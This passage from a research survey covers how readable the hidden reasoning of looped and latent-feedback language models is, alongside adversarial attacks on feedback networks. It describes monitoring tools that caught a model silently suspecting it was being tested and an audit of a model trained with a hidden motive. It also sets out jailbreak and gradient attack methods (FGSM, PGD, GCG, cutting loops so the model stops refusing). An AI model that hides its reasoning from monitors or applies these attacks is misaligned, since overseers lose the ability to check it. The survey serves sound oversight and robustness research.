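| 4 | A separator mark | 5, 8, 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 44, 4 |
| 6 | A separator mark | 30, 332 |
| 7 | 70 | 74, 370 |

The numbers appear in the same order as in the written solution. The first state contains 3 and 10, and the second contains their product, 30. The fourth contains 5 and 8, and the fifth contains their product, 40. The 30 appears again in the sixth state, just before the model uses it in the final sum.

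To find out how common this was, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that works backwards from the answer. For Carmen's problem, it would search the ten most likely tokens of earlier states for 30 and 40, and then for the numbers that produce each of them. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, it found the dataset's own solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. This rose to 65% when other valid solutions also counted, and to 93% when the program could take the starting numbers from the question.

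In the other three models, the program found a valid solution for 65% to 71% of correct answers, but only 8% to 17% if the starting numbers had to appear in the hidden states. Those models mostly stored results without the starting numbers used to calculate them. Taking starting numbers from the question seems fair, since the model can look them up there too. The matches are also unlikely to be due to chance, because when the program searched for solutions to five other problems of the same length, it solved at least one of the five only 2% to 8% of the time.

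### Checking a trace without an answer key

An overseer usually won't know the correct solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to extract the reasoning without it. Their second method takes the most likely whole number in each state and lists the calculations that could have produced it. In Carmen's problem, 40 could be 5 × 8 or 30 + 10. The method tells these apart by changing the question. If Carmen solves 9 sudokus instead of 8, the state should decode to 45 if it holds 5 × 8 and stay at 40 if it holds 30 + 10. The method makes three such changes for each step and accepts a trace only if every step passes.

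On 460 suitable problems, this method produced a verified trace for 93% of the correct answers by the GPT-2 version of Coconut when each step had to pass at least one of three checks. The figure fell to 84% when each step had to pass two checks and to 67% when it had to pass all three. Overall, the method verified traces for only a minority of wrong answers, at a rate up to 62 percentage points lower than for correct ones.

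This difference matters for oversight because a missing trace can be a sign that an answer may be wrong. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and the tool verifies a trace for 80% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones. An answer with a verified trace would then be right 76% of the time, and an answer without one 21% of the time. A person could check the answers without verified traces first, without knowing any of the correct answers.

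But the warning wouldn't explain what went wrong. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model may skip steps when it errs, which makes a miscalculation more likely. The backwards search found a valid solution for 24% to 36% of wrong answers, but in those cases the hidden states encoded an incorrect solution more strongly.

A wrong answer in these tests is also a failure of skill. A model that carried out a harmful plan competently would make no such mistake, so a missing trace might not reveal the plan. If the pattern held, the model's reasoning would be among the easier kind to decode, and a monitor would have to recognise the plan from the content of that reasoning, which school maths problems can't test.

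### When readable states do no work

On the logic puzzles, the hidden states were almost unnecessary. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent reasoning early and made the models answer immediately, the models nearly always gave the same answer as before, even with no hidden states. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it.

This was surprising because Coconut had seemed to benefit much from latent reasoning. On the harder puzzles, its GPT-2 version answered 98% correctly, compared with 74% for a model that wrote out its reasoning and 76% for one that answered immediately. To find the cause, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer in all three ways, so that each method had the same training. Coconut then scored the same with and without its hidden states on both sets of puzzles, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 points. Most of the advantage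 had therefore come from the training, and the models barely used the hidden states that researchers might try to decipher.

Hao and colleagues used puzzles of this kind to argue that one hidden state can represent several possible next steps. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim with a control model that followed the same training schedule as Coconut but received learned filler tokens where Coconut receives its own hidden states. If feedback produced the search-like pattern, the control shouldn't have shown it, but it did so about as clearly as Coconut. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but was trained on a disturbed schedule showed the reverse, with the correct route becoming less likely as the reasoning went on.

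They then removed the hidden states, or the filler tokens, and measured accuracy again. All the models in the table are based on GPT-2 Small, and the figures are percentages.

| Model | Logic | Logic, states removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, states removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, disturbed schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
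| Control with filler tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

The arithmetic results show that how easily a hidden state can be read is a poor guide to how much the model uses it. Intermediate results from the written solutions were easier to find in the control than in CODI. Yet the control lost only 5 points when the researchers removed its filler tokens, while CODI lost 16 points without its hidden states. The version with the disturbed schedule even improved without them.

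Hidden states can still matter a great deal, as Coconut's fall from 36% to 8% shows. In another test, Aswal and colleagues gave the models a different maths problem and inserted the hidden states from the original one. Replacing all the states moved Coconut and CODI strongly back towards their answers to the original problem, whereas replacing a single state had little effect. The influence was concentrated in a small part of each state. Deleting that part lowered accuracy on arithmetic, while deleting a random part of the same size had no effect. A monitor could focus on the influential part, but the method that locates it doesn't reveal what it means.

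Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their evidence isn't causal. Changing the number of sudokus shows that the decoded number changes with the calculation, which is better evidence than the number alone. However, the model may calculate 45 in a hidden state and still get its answer another way. They reply that written reasoning isn't always faithful either, yet people have used it to catch models cheating.

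That is a good reason to use translation as an alarm, because a suspicious translation can prompt an investigation even if the translation is misleading. It is a weaker reason to treat a harmless translation as proof of safety, since the decisive computation may have happened elsewhere. Aswal and colleagues warn that an auditor may watch the wrong features and miss the ones that drive the behaviour.

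### A looped model without written steps to imitate

Coconut and CODI were trained to turn the steps of written solutions into hidden ones, but Huginn, the looped model by Geiping and colleagues, was not. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to reply with only the answer, and ran its four looping layers 16 times. It got 19% of the problems right.

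Lu and colleagues decoded the model's states with ordinary vocabulary projection, and again after passing each state through the model's two final layers, which normally turn the result of the last round into a prediction. The two methods often disagreed about the same state. For the fourth looping layer, projection gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the final layers gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. For the first looping layer, projection gave mostly numbers, and the final layers gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". An analyst using only one method would have concluded that part of the loop was unreadable. Lu and colleagues think the fourth layer may be unusual because both the next round and the final layers have to use its output.

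The researchers looked for step-by-step reasoning using the method that worked best for each layer. If the model solves a problem such as 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should become likely first, and the answer, 7, some rounds later. They examined 67 problems that Huginn had solved. Both numbers became likelier in the first few rounds, with the answer ahead. In most examples, the intermediate result overtook the answer at around the sixth round. This could mean that the model was reconsidering its answer, but the researchers left this open.

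Huginn may not have reasoned in steps, in which case no decoder could find them. On a standard set of school maths problems, raising the number of loops from 4 to 32 increased its accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.9%, and even 256 loops brought no further gain. When it could write out its reasoning, it reached 25% under strict marking and 38% under lenient marking. Lu and colleagues also say that latent steps may exist in a subtler form than their tools can detect. In the circle task described earlier, Sesodia and colleagues did find intermediate steps in a looped transformer, but they used probes trained on the correct answers. An overseer who doesn't know what the steps should be couldn't train such probes.

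### Whether the results would survive scale

Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may come from how Coconut and CODI were trained. A model that starts from written solutions can compress them and keep the numbers in the same places. If a model instead learns latent reasoning during pretraining, or from rewards for correct answers alone, nothing in its training keeps its hidden states close to words. Huginn fits this prediction, but it differs from Coconut and CODI in too many other ways to confirm it.

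The evidence on whether model size matters is mixed. CODI's rate of verified traces changed by at most 8 points between GPT-2 and Llama, but Coconut's fell by up to 49 points. Llama has only about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, and both are very small by current standards. Another sign of trouble is that the Llama version of CODI needed about 5,000 tokens to cover 90% of the total probability, so a list of the ten most likely tokens leaves out most of what the projection contains. In the other three models, the top ten usually covered at least 90%.

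Longer reasoning would also make a complete trace harder to verify. Suppose a tool can verify each step 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would verify all of a six-step trace 74% of the time, but all of a 100-step trace only 0.6% of the time, so an overseer would have to rely on verified parts of the longer trace.

Whether reasoning in hidden states can be translated into words may depend most on its content. Numbers suit these methods because they often take up a single token and change predictably when the question changes. A thought such as "The user seems to trust me" doesn't fit in a single token and has no operand to change. Even in arithmetic, Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found the operators, such as plus or times, and had to infer them from the numbers.

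### A feedback channel built from words

DiffusionGemma has 26 billion parameters, far more than the other models here, and its feedback has proved much easier to translate into words. It revises a whole draft several times and passes a vector for each position from one revision to the next. Each vector is a weighted average of token embeddings, so the design ties the feedback to the vocabulary from the start. If the model considers "cat" 70% likely at a position and "dog" 30% likely, the vector is 0.7 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.3 times that of "dog".

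The model performed just as well on programming, competition maths and science questions when Engels and colleagues reduced each vector to its eight most likely tokens and levelled out the probabilities of the rest. Keeping every token with a probability of at least 3% worked too. This goes further than decoding, because the model had to work with only what the translation preserved. It would have performed worse if essential reasoning had been in the part they levelled out.

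They also checked whether the tokens made sense. In responses to 800 user prompts, most tokens above a minimum probability were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one, or were close to it in meaning. The top-eight lists were harder to interpret because, late in the process, the model often gives one word nearly all the probability, and the other seven are more or less arbitrary.

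Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, the ability to read a model's snapshots, from algorithmic transparency, the ability to explain how the model gets from one snapshot to the next. DiffusionGemma has less algorithmic transparency than an ordinary model because every word in the draft can change at each revision and later words can influence earlier ones. The model's conclusion could therefore shape the steps that appear to lead to it. In case studies, Engels and colleagues found initial evidence that DiffusionGemma sometimes reasons out of order.

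In tests adapted from those of Guan and colleagues, DiffusionGemma's output was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4's. But Engels and colleagues warn that future models with latent reasoning could have much more opaque hidden states if they use a different design or are trained with a large amount of reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes. Their benchmarks also measure only whether the model can still do the task. Translation could lose information unrelated to the task, which is the kind an overseer would worry about, without lowering the score.

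The case suggests that developers have some control over readability. Coconut passes on its hidden state unchanged, whereas DiffusionGemma first turns the state into word probabilities. The latent feedback design by Tirosh and colleagues similarly sends back the probabilities of the 1,024 most likely tokens, but a list that long could carry far more information than a reader would notice.

### Translating hidden states into sentences

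Vocabulary projection yields separate tokens, which can express a number more easily than a suspicion. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce whole sentences. The method uses three copies of a language model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the hidden states. The second turns a state into a written explanation, and the third tries to rebuild the state from the explanation alone. Training rewards the second and third copies for making the rebuilt state resemble the original.

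Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this training doesn't explicitly reward explanations for being readable or faithful. The two copies could develop a private code that looks like English. However, in all three Claude models they tested, the explanations became more informative as training went on. For example, the explanations revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

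The method has already found things missing from the model's written reasoning. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the explanations indicated in 16% of cases that Claude suspected a test, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a common programming benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. The low rate in real conversations suggests that the method doesn't report suspicion regardless of the input.

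A harder trial used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Automated auditors had to find the motive without seeing the training data. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. Even with the new method, they failed at least 85% of the time, even though the model's behaviour contained many clues.

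Sometimes the explanations are false. For example, one mentioned a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. People can find this kind of error by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way, so Anthropic looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods. The amount of computation is another obstacle, because each explanation takes hundreds of tokens. At 300 tokens per state, explaining one state for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens.

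The Jacobian lens, another of Anthropic's tools, takes much less compute to run, since it applies one matrix per layer. It reads out concepts from a model's middle layers, using averaged tables of slopes like those that describe fixed points. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that leaves the noisiest data out of these averages. It found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they describe this result as preliminary. The objection about causes applies here too. Aswal and colleagues cite a case in which the original lens suggested that a model was using a particular strategy, but interventions on the model did not support this.

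These tools were developed for models that still write out their reasoning. Latent feedback could make them harder to use, because a translator has to suit the hidden states it reads. In Huginn, a method that worked on one layer failed on another layer of the same loop.

Anthropic now relies more on such tools, partly because written reasoning reveals less. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. His team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models are already built on tools that translate hidden states into text. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line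 of defence, so developers can use them to supplement a readable chain of thought but not yet to replace it.

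## Whether feedback protects networks against adversarial inputs

Tools that read hidden states can help overseers notice a network's errors, but attackers may be able to cause errors deliberately with adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that rarely fool people. Because the human brain has top-down feedback, researchers who take inspiration from it expected feedback to make artificial networks more robust too. Most tests of this idea used image classifiers.

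### How attackers use gradients

During training, gradients show how to change a network's weights to reduce its errors. An attacker can use the same calculation to change the image instead, and make the error larger. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the image, written as a list of colour values between 0 and 1, and L measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient ∇L shows whether raising each value would increase L. If it would, FGSM raises that value by ε; otherwise, FGSM lowers it by ε. A small ε keeps the change hard to see. A common choice is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale.

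Changes this small can work because their effects add up across many values. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Suppose each value affects the score for "cat" with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, each in the worst direction, the score moves by about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only 0.02, so a network that copes well with noise can still be easy to attack.

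Stronger methods take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. The basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a random point within the limit and moves the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. Attacks can be targeted, meaning they try to produce a particular wrong answer, or untargeted, meaning any wrong answer counts as success.

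Feedback could weaken these attacks by pulling a disturbed state back towards what the network predicts. In the earlier predictive-coding example, the middle layer without a layer above it settles at half the input, so raising the input from 10 to 11 moves it from 5 to 5.5. With a top layer that predicts 4, the same change moves it from 4.8 to 5.2, which is a fifth less. But a real network forms its predictions from the same manipulated image. If the attack causes errors in the higher layers on the first pass, their feedback could reinforce those errors.

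### Early results with image classifiers

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, gave a classifier a feedback path that reconstructs an early layer's features from the class scores. (This is a different group from the Huang and colleagues who tested latent feedback.) The network blends the reconstruction with the original features, classifies the image again and can repeat the process. They first trained it on ordinary images of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. It resisted FGSM and a 40-step PGD attack better than the same network without feedback, and training with more rounds of feedback made it more resistant.

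They then combined feedback with adversarial training. The table shows the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks they tried. Both columns are for adversarially trained networks.

| Images | Network | Size limit | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 7 layers | 0.1 | 77.1% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40-layer ResNet | 8/255 | 42.3% | 48.9% |

Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was about 79% with or without feedback, so the gain did not come with worse normal performance. However, the feedback network was also trained to make the reconstructed features of a manipulated image resemble those of the clean original, so the feedback loop may not account for all of the gain.

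Choksi and colleagues attacked their predictive versions of VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 with photographs from ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection. They chose 1,000 images that the network classified correctly at every time step, and tried to make it give a preset wrong answer for each. On average, attacks succeeded less often as the feedback ran for more time steps, although the trend reversed at a few settings. They report the success rate as a change from the original classifier's, not as accuracy under attack. They acknowledge that their networks "remain far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses", and suggest this is because they didn't use adversarial training.

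The same paper shows that a weak baseline can easily make feedback look more useful than it is. Choksi and colleagues re-examined an earlier recurrent predictive-coding classifier that had seemed about ten percentage points more accurate than its feedforward counterpart on ordinary images. A better training schedule raised the feedforward network's accuracy from about 60% to 70%, and an extra normalisation step brought it to 72%, level with the recurrent network.

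Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, tested which of predictive coding's two corrections matters: the pull towards the prediction from above, or the error correction that improves a layer's own prediction for the layer below. They built a network with three convolutional layers for CIFAR-10, ran it for ten steps and measured the median change that targeted PGD and BIM attacks needed to fool it:

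- With top-down predictions, the attacks needed larger changes than against the ordinary feedforward version.
- With error correction alone, the network was about as easy to fool as the feedforward version.
- When they added error correction to the top-down predictions, the network became slightly less robust than with the predictions alone.

Alamia and colleagues think error correction fails because the prediction error contains the adversarial manipulation, so correcting for it emphasizes the part of the image the network should ignore. If they are right, the protection comes from the top-down predictions, and a network that follows predictive-coding theory more completely could be less robust.

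### Feedback and neural noise

Networks with feedback often differ from their feedforward counterparts in other ways, such as size or recurrent connections within a layer. *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2025) controlled for both. All its networks had three layers with recurrent connections and processed each CIFAR-10 image for ten steps. Half of them also had a connection from the top layer to the bottom one. The networks without it had wider layers, so both kinds had about 1.6 million parameters.

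Brain cells are noisy, so the researchers also trained networks with and without dropout, which here switched off a random half of the units. They trained ten networks for each of the four combinations, because networks of the same design can differ considerably by chance.

On images with random noise, feedback lowered accuracy in networks trained without dropout and raised it in networks trained with dropout. The adversarial images were made using FGSM, with perturbation limits from 0.01 to 0.05. At the higher limits, feedback helped even without dropout, but feedback combined with dropout did best.

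Greco and colleagues conclude that feedback alone does not make a network robust. Their results with random noise support this better than their adversarial results do. They suggest that dropout stops units from depending too closely on one another but makes their activity more erratic, and that feedback then stabilises it. In networks with both dropout and feedback, the combined signal in the first layer varied in fewer independent ways than the input signal alone. They point out that earlier studies of feedback in image classifiers hadn't used dropout, which could explain those studies' mixed results.

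### How hidden gradients can look like robustness

The main objection to all such results is that a network can defeat a gradient-based attack without being robust, because the attack fails if it can't find a useful gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), three security researchers describe three ways in which a defence can hide its gradients:

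- **Broken gradients:** part of the network uses an operation, such as a sudden switch, that has no useful slope.
- **Random gradients:** the network contains noise, so a gradient from one run can point in the wrong direction for the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients:** the network feeds its output back in many times, so the gradient has to pass through a very deep computation and may shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

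Feedback can cause the third problem by itself. For example, the two-state unit from the section on circuits, x ← 1.25x − 0.25x³, ends almost exactly at 1 if it starts at 0.1 and runs for 30 steps. The gradient of this result with respect to the starting value is only about 0.00002. A gradient that small is easily lost among rounding errors, so an attacker who relied on it could conclude that the starting value hardly matters. Yet lowering the starting value by 0.2, to −0.1, sends the unit to −1.

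Athalye and colleagues also showed how to get around each problem. If the gradient is broken, the attacker runs the network as usual but substitutes a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the network is noisy, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. If the loop is long, the attacker can rewrite the problem so that the gradient no longer passes through every round. They examined nine defences presented at a leading conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

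The checklist for detecting hidden gradients has five warning signs, including a one-step attack that beats an iterative one and an attack without gradients that beats one with full access to the network. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that defences based on random noise often owe their apparent robustness to hidden gradients, and that a defence can pass all five checks and still be weak.

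The studies of feedback vary widely in how well they guard against this problem.

| Study | What the gradient attack targeted | Attack without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The first pass and, separately, the whole unrolled loop | Yes, for both |
| Choksi and colleagues | The network's answer at each time step | On 100 images, for one network |
| Alamia and colleagues | The network unrolled for ten steps | No |
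| Greco and colleagues | A separate small network | No |
| *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* | The classifier without its predictive-coding defence | No |

None of these researchers averaged gradients over random noise. Only Greco and colleagues built noise into their networks, and their attack did not use those networks' gradients.

Huang and colleagues took the most precautions, but their results contain the clearest sign of hidden gradients. An attacker who uses the whole loop has more information than one who uses only the first pass, and should do at least as well. On CIFAR-10, however, the feedback network kept 49.4% accuracy under the whole-loop attack and 48.9% under the first-pass attack. When the network averaged its answers over all passes, it kept 55.0% under the whole-loop attack and 48.7% under the first-pass attack. Huang and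 colleagues explain that their network contains switches for which they had to approximate the gradient, and that the unrolled loop is very deep. These are two of the three problems that Athalye and colleagues describe.

The attack without gradients supports the same conclusion. It estimates the best direction by trying small changes, which is usually much less effective than using the gradient. Against the ordinary network, it left 66.6% accuracy, while the gradient attack left 42.3%. Against the whole feedback loop, the two attacks left 51.5% and 49.4%, so the gradient through the loop gave the attacker little extra help. Huang and colleagues were right to report the lowest accuracy under any attack, but a better approximation of the gradient might lower it further and shrink the gain of 6.6 points.

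Alamia and colleagues unrolled every version for ten steps to keep the depth constant. This doesn't fully equalise the gradients, because the feedforward version passes nothing from one step to the next, so its gradient travels through the network only once. With feedback, the gradient also travels back through earlier steps. The comparison between the two kinds of correction is more convincing than the comparison with the feedforward network, since both corrections carry information between steps.

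Greco and colleagues calculated their altered images on a separate two-layer network and showed them to the recurrent networks, so hidden gradients in the recurrent networks can't explain the results. But this is a weak attack. It tests how the networks handle images that fool another classifier, and doesn't test how they would fare against an attacker with access to their weights.

The predictive-coding defence in the last row of the table, which cleans up images for an ordinary classifier, has the same weakness. After the cleaning, the classifiers correctly identified 81% to 84% of the altered handwritten digits that had fooled them. But the attacker didn't know about the cleaning. Athalye and colleagues describe a simple attack on such defences that runs the cleaning step as usual but calculates the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged.

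### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training was one of two defences in the survey by Athalye and colleagues that did not rely on hidden gradients. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.031, it kept 47% accuracy under their attacks. Four of the seven defences that relied on hidden gradients fell to 0%.

The network by Huang and colleagues reached 48.9% at nearly the same limit, but only by combining feedback with adversarial training. Their ordinary network reached 42.3% with adversarial training alone, so most of the protection came from the training and at most 6.6 points from the feedback. The 47% figure dates from 2018 and comes from a different network, so it doesn't show that feedback beats the best adversarial training. Neither Alamia and colleagues nor Greco and colleagues compared their networks with adversarially trained ones.

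Feedback would still be useful if it worked against attacks that developers hadn't anticipated. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and Athalye and colleagues note that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. Choksi and colleagues trained their feedback connections without manipulated images or labels. With their default settings, feedback helped with several kinds of random noise, but they had to tune its strength to improve the overall score across 19 kinds of image damage.

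### Jailbreaks and the number of loops

For a language model, the closest equivalent of an adversarial image is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to help with a request it would normally refuse. The attacker doesn't have to keep the change small. Some jailbreaks are ordinary sentences, and others are strings of odd characters found with gradients, much as in image attacks. Researchers have measured how the number of loops affects harmful answers and resistance to jailbreaks, mostly in the Ouro models.

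*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, reports that Ouro's answers to 330 harmful requests became safer as the number of loops rose. The improvement continued from five to eight loops, although training had used only four. The model's hidden states also separated harmful from harmless requests more clearly. But these were plain requests that made no attempt to trick the model.

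Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* by reducing the number of loops, which an operator might do to save money. When they cut the loops of a 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model from four to two, its accuracy on school maths fell only from 78% to 69%, but the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%.

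After a single loop, a simple probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the model often failed to refuse the harmful ones. Azizi and colleagues identified a direction in the hidden state that drives refusals. When they removed it from another Ouro model running all four loops, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 95% to 13%. After one loop, this direction had not yet reached its final form.

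An ordinary model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept 63% of its maths ability and 89% of the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests after two of its 28 layers were removed. The Ouro model with one loop kept 40% of its maths ability but only 16% of the gap. The danger is therefore that a looped model can remain useful after much of its safety training has stopped working.

Safety training had shaped the model's behaviour at full depth, and that behaviour didn't carry over to shorter runs, so the higher rate of harmful answers with fewer loops doesn't mean that loops themselves protect a model. Azizi and colleagues largely solved the problem by choosing the number of loops at random during safety training. After standard safety training, Huginn's harmful-answer rate was 19% at four loops and 3% at 32. With random depths, the rate stayed at or below 4% at every setting they tested.

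Jailbreaks removed much of the benefit of extra loops. Azizi and colleagues tested three standard jailbreak templates, such as one that asks the model to play a character without morals. In the larger Ouro model, using four loops instead of one lowered the rate of harmful answers from 45% to 8% on plain requests, but only from 83% to 72% with the strongest template.

Stronger attacks can reverse this pattern. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) optimised jailbreaks separately for one, two, three and four loops, then tested each set at every loop count. Plain harmful requests succeeded less often with more loops, but jailbreaks could succeed more often. In versions of the smaller model with standard safety training, jailbreaks had little success at two loops and much more at three and four. The larger model was most vulnerable at three loops, so a safety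 test at the usual four would have missed the worst case.

Hidden gradients don't seem to have protected these models. One of the attacks, GCG, uses gradients to choose a string of text to add to the request. Its average success rates across all depths against the released versions of Ouro were as follows.

| Model | Optimised for the same number of loops | Optimised for a different number |
|---|---|---|
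| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | 74% | 55% |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion parameters | 82% | 74% |

The attack worked better when the attacker calculated gradients through the right number of loops, so those gradients were useful. Four loops may be too few to hide them, and the result could be different with 32. Jailbreaks also often transferred between depths. In another method, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. An attacker who used this method and could try one jailbreak from each of the four sets succeeded with 98% of harmful requests to the larger model.

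Wang and colleagues propose a defence called SafeBridge, which trains the model to be safe at several depths and gives later loops direct access to the second loop's hidden state. It reduced the overall success rate of jailbreaks from 50% to 5% in the smaller model and from 66% to 10% in the larger one, while ordinary safety training reduced it only to about 21% and 44%. However, the researchers describe one collection of attacks for each model size, rather than a separate one for each trained version. If all versions faced the same collection, nobody optimised an attack against SafeBridge itself. The image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had looked strong until somebody optimised attacks against them.

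An attacker with access to a model's internals could also disturb the loop directly. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) describes a test that added random noise to the loop's starting state. Models that reread the prompt in every round were robust. Ouro and another model that only carry their state forward were fragile, and with strong noise they stopped refusing requests before they lost the ability to write normal language. The number of loops didn't predict which models would be robust. Rereading the prompt helps a model recover from a disturbed state, but it offers no obvious protection against a jailbreak, because the model also rereads the malicious text in every round.

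All these language-model experiments test loops that reuse the same layers. They don't test descending connections that carry predictions, which produced the gains in vision, or latent feedback between tokens. They also don't test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. It is therefore unknown whether feedback would make an AI agent easier or harder to hijack this way.

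## Whether the behaviour of feedback networks can be predicted and steered

Even without an attacker, a network with feedback can behave unexpectedly when it runs for more steps than anyone tested. Small changes in its hidden state return as input and may then fade or grow. Changes that people make to correct the network may also fade or grow in this way.

### When a loop settles

The simplest loop multiplies a number by a constant and adds another constant:

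> xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b

The table shows what happens for three values of a, starting from 0 with b = 1.

| Step | a = 0.5 | a = 1.1 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.31 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 15.9 | 0 |
| 30 | 2.000 | 164.5 | 0 |

With a = 0.5, the value settles at the fixed point b/(1 − a) = 2, like the single unit described earlier. With a = 1.1, an error of 0.01 grows by 10% at every step, reaching 0.17 after 30 steps and 138 after 100. This loop also has a fixed point, at −10, but the value moves away from it unless it starts exactly there. With a = −1, the value alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

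In a network with many units, the table of slopes from the section on circuits takes the place of a. If deviations grow, the state can drift to values that never occurred in training, where the network's output may be poor. A short test does little to predict this drift. For example, the loops with a = 0.5 and a = 1.1 differ by only 0.6 after two steps.

### Keeping a language model's feedback stable

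This problem arises in the full-bandwidth transformer, Wang and colleagues' latent feedback model. When it writes a 300-token answer, its hidden state goes round the feedback loop about 300 times, but training is limited to a few rounds because each extra pass over the text adds about as much computation as the first.

To save computation, they trained the model without feedback for the first 75% of the run, then added feedback passes. They scored its predictions after every pass, so it also learned to work without feedback.

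A version trained with at most two passes did well with two, but with more passes its prediction errors rose and its hidden states didn't settle. A likely reason is that the second pass in training received states from the first, which ran without feedback. The model was therefore never trained on states that feedback had already changed, although it receives such states at nearly every token when it generates text.

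When Wang and colleagues used three passes for just 3% of the training batches, the errors stayed flat over 30 passes, and in a longer test the model remained stable over 1,000. They don't know exactly why three passes are enough. They also added small random noise to the returned states during training, but a model trained without it was just as stable.

The 3% recipe worked for a model trained on 200 billion tokens and failed for one trained on 400 billion. Wang and colleagues restored stability by using three passes throughout the last quarter of training, or by raising the final stage from three passes to four. A recipe that is stable in a small trial may therefore be unstable in a larger run.

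The next table compares a stable 400-billion-token version with ordinary models of the same size, all trained to follow instructions. The figures are percentages of problems solved, with three attempts allowed in the programming tests.

| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 68.4 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 70.7 |
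| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 46.4 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 44.9 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 46.4 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 40.3 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.4 |

The model with feedback did better than the ordinary model trained on the same text in all four tests, and in the two maths tests it also did better than the ordinary model trained on 2.5 times as much text. Feedback slowed text generation by only 2.3%. But it made training take 1.5 times as much computation on the same text. The table has no ordinary model trained with that much computation, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the extra computation.

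Feedback also made some answers shorter. Before instruction training, the median answer fell from 486 tokens to 467 on competition maths and from 231 to 224 on school maths, but programs for HumanEval grew from 96 to 108. Answers shortened more when the prompt contained no worked examples, and less after instruction training. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on solutions written by ordinary models teaches the feedback model to spell everything out as they do. Training it on its own solutions might preserve the shorter style, which would leave overseers with less to read.

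### Running a loop for longer than in training

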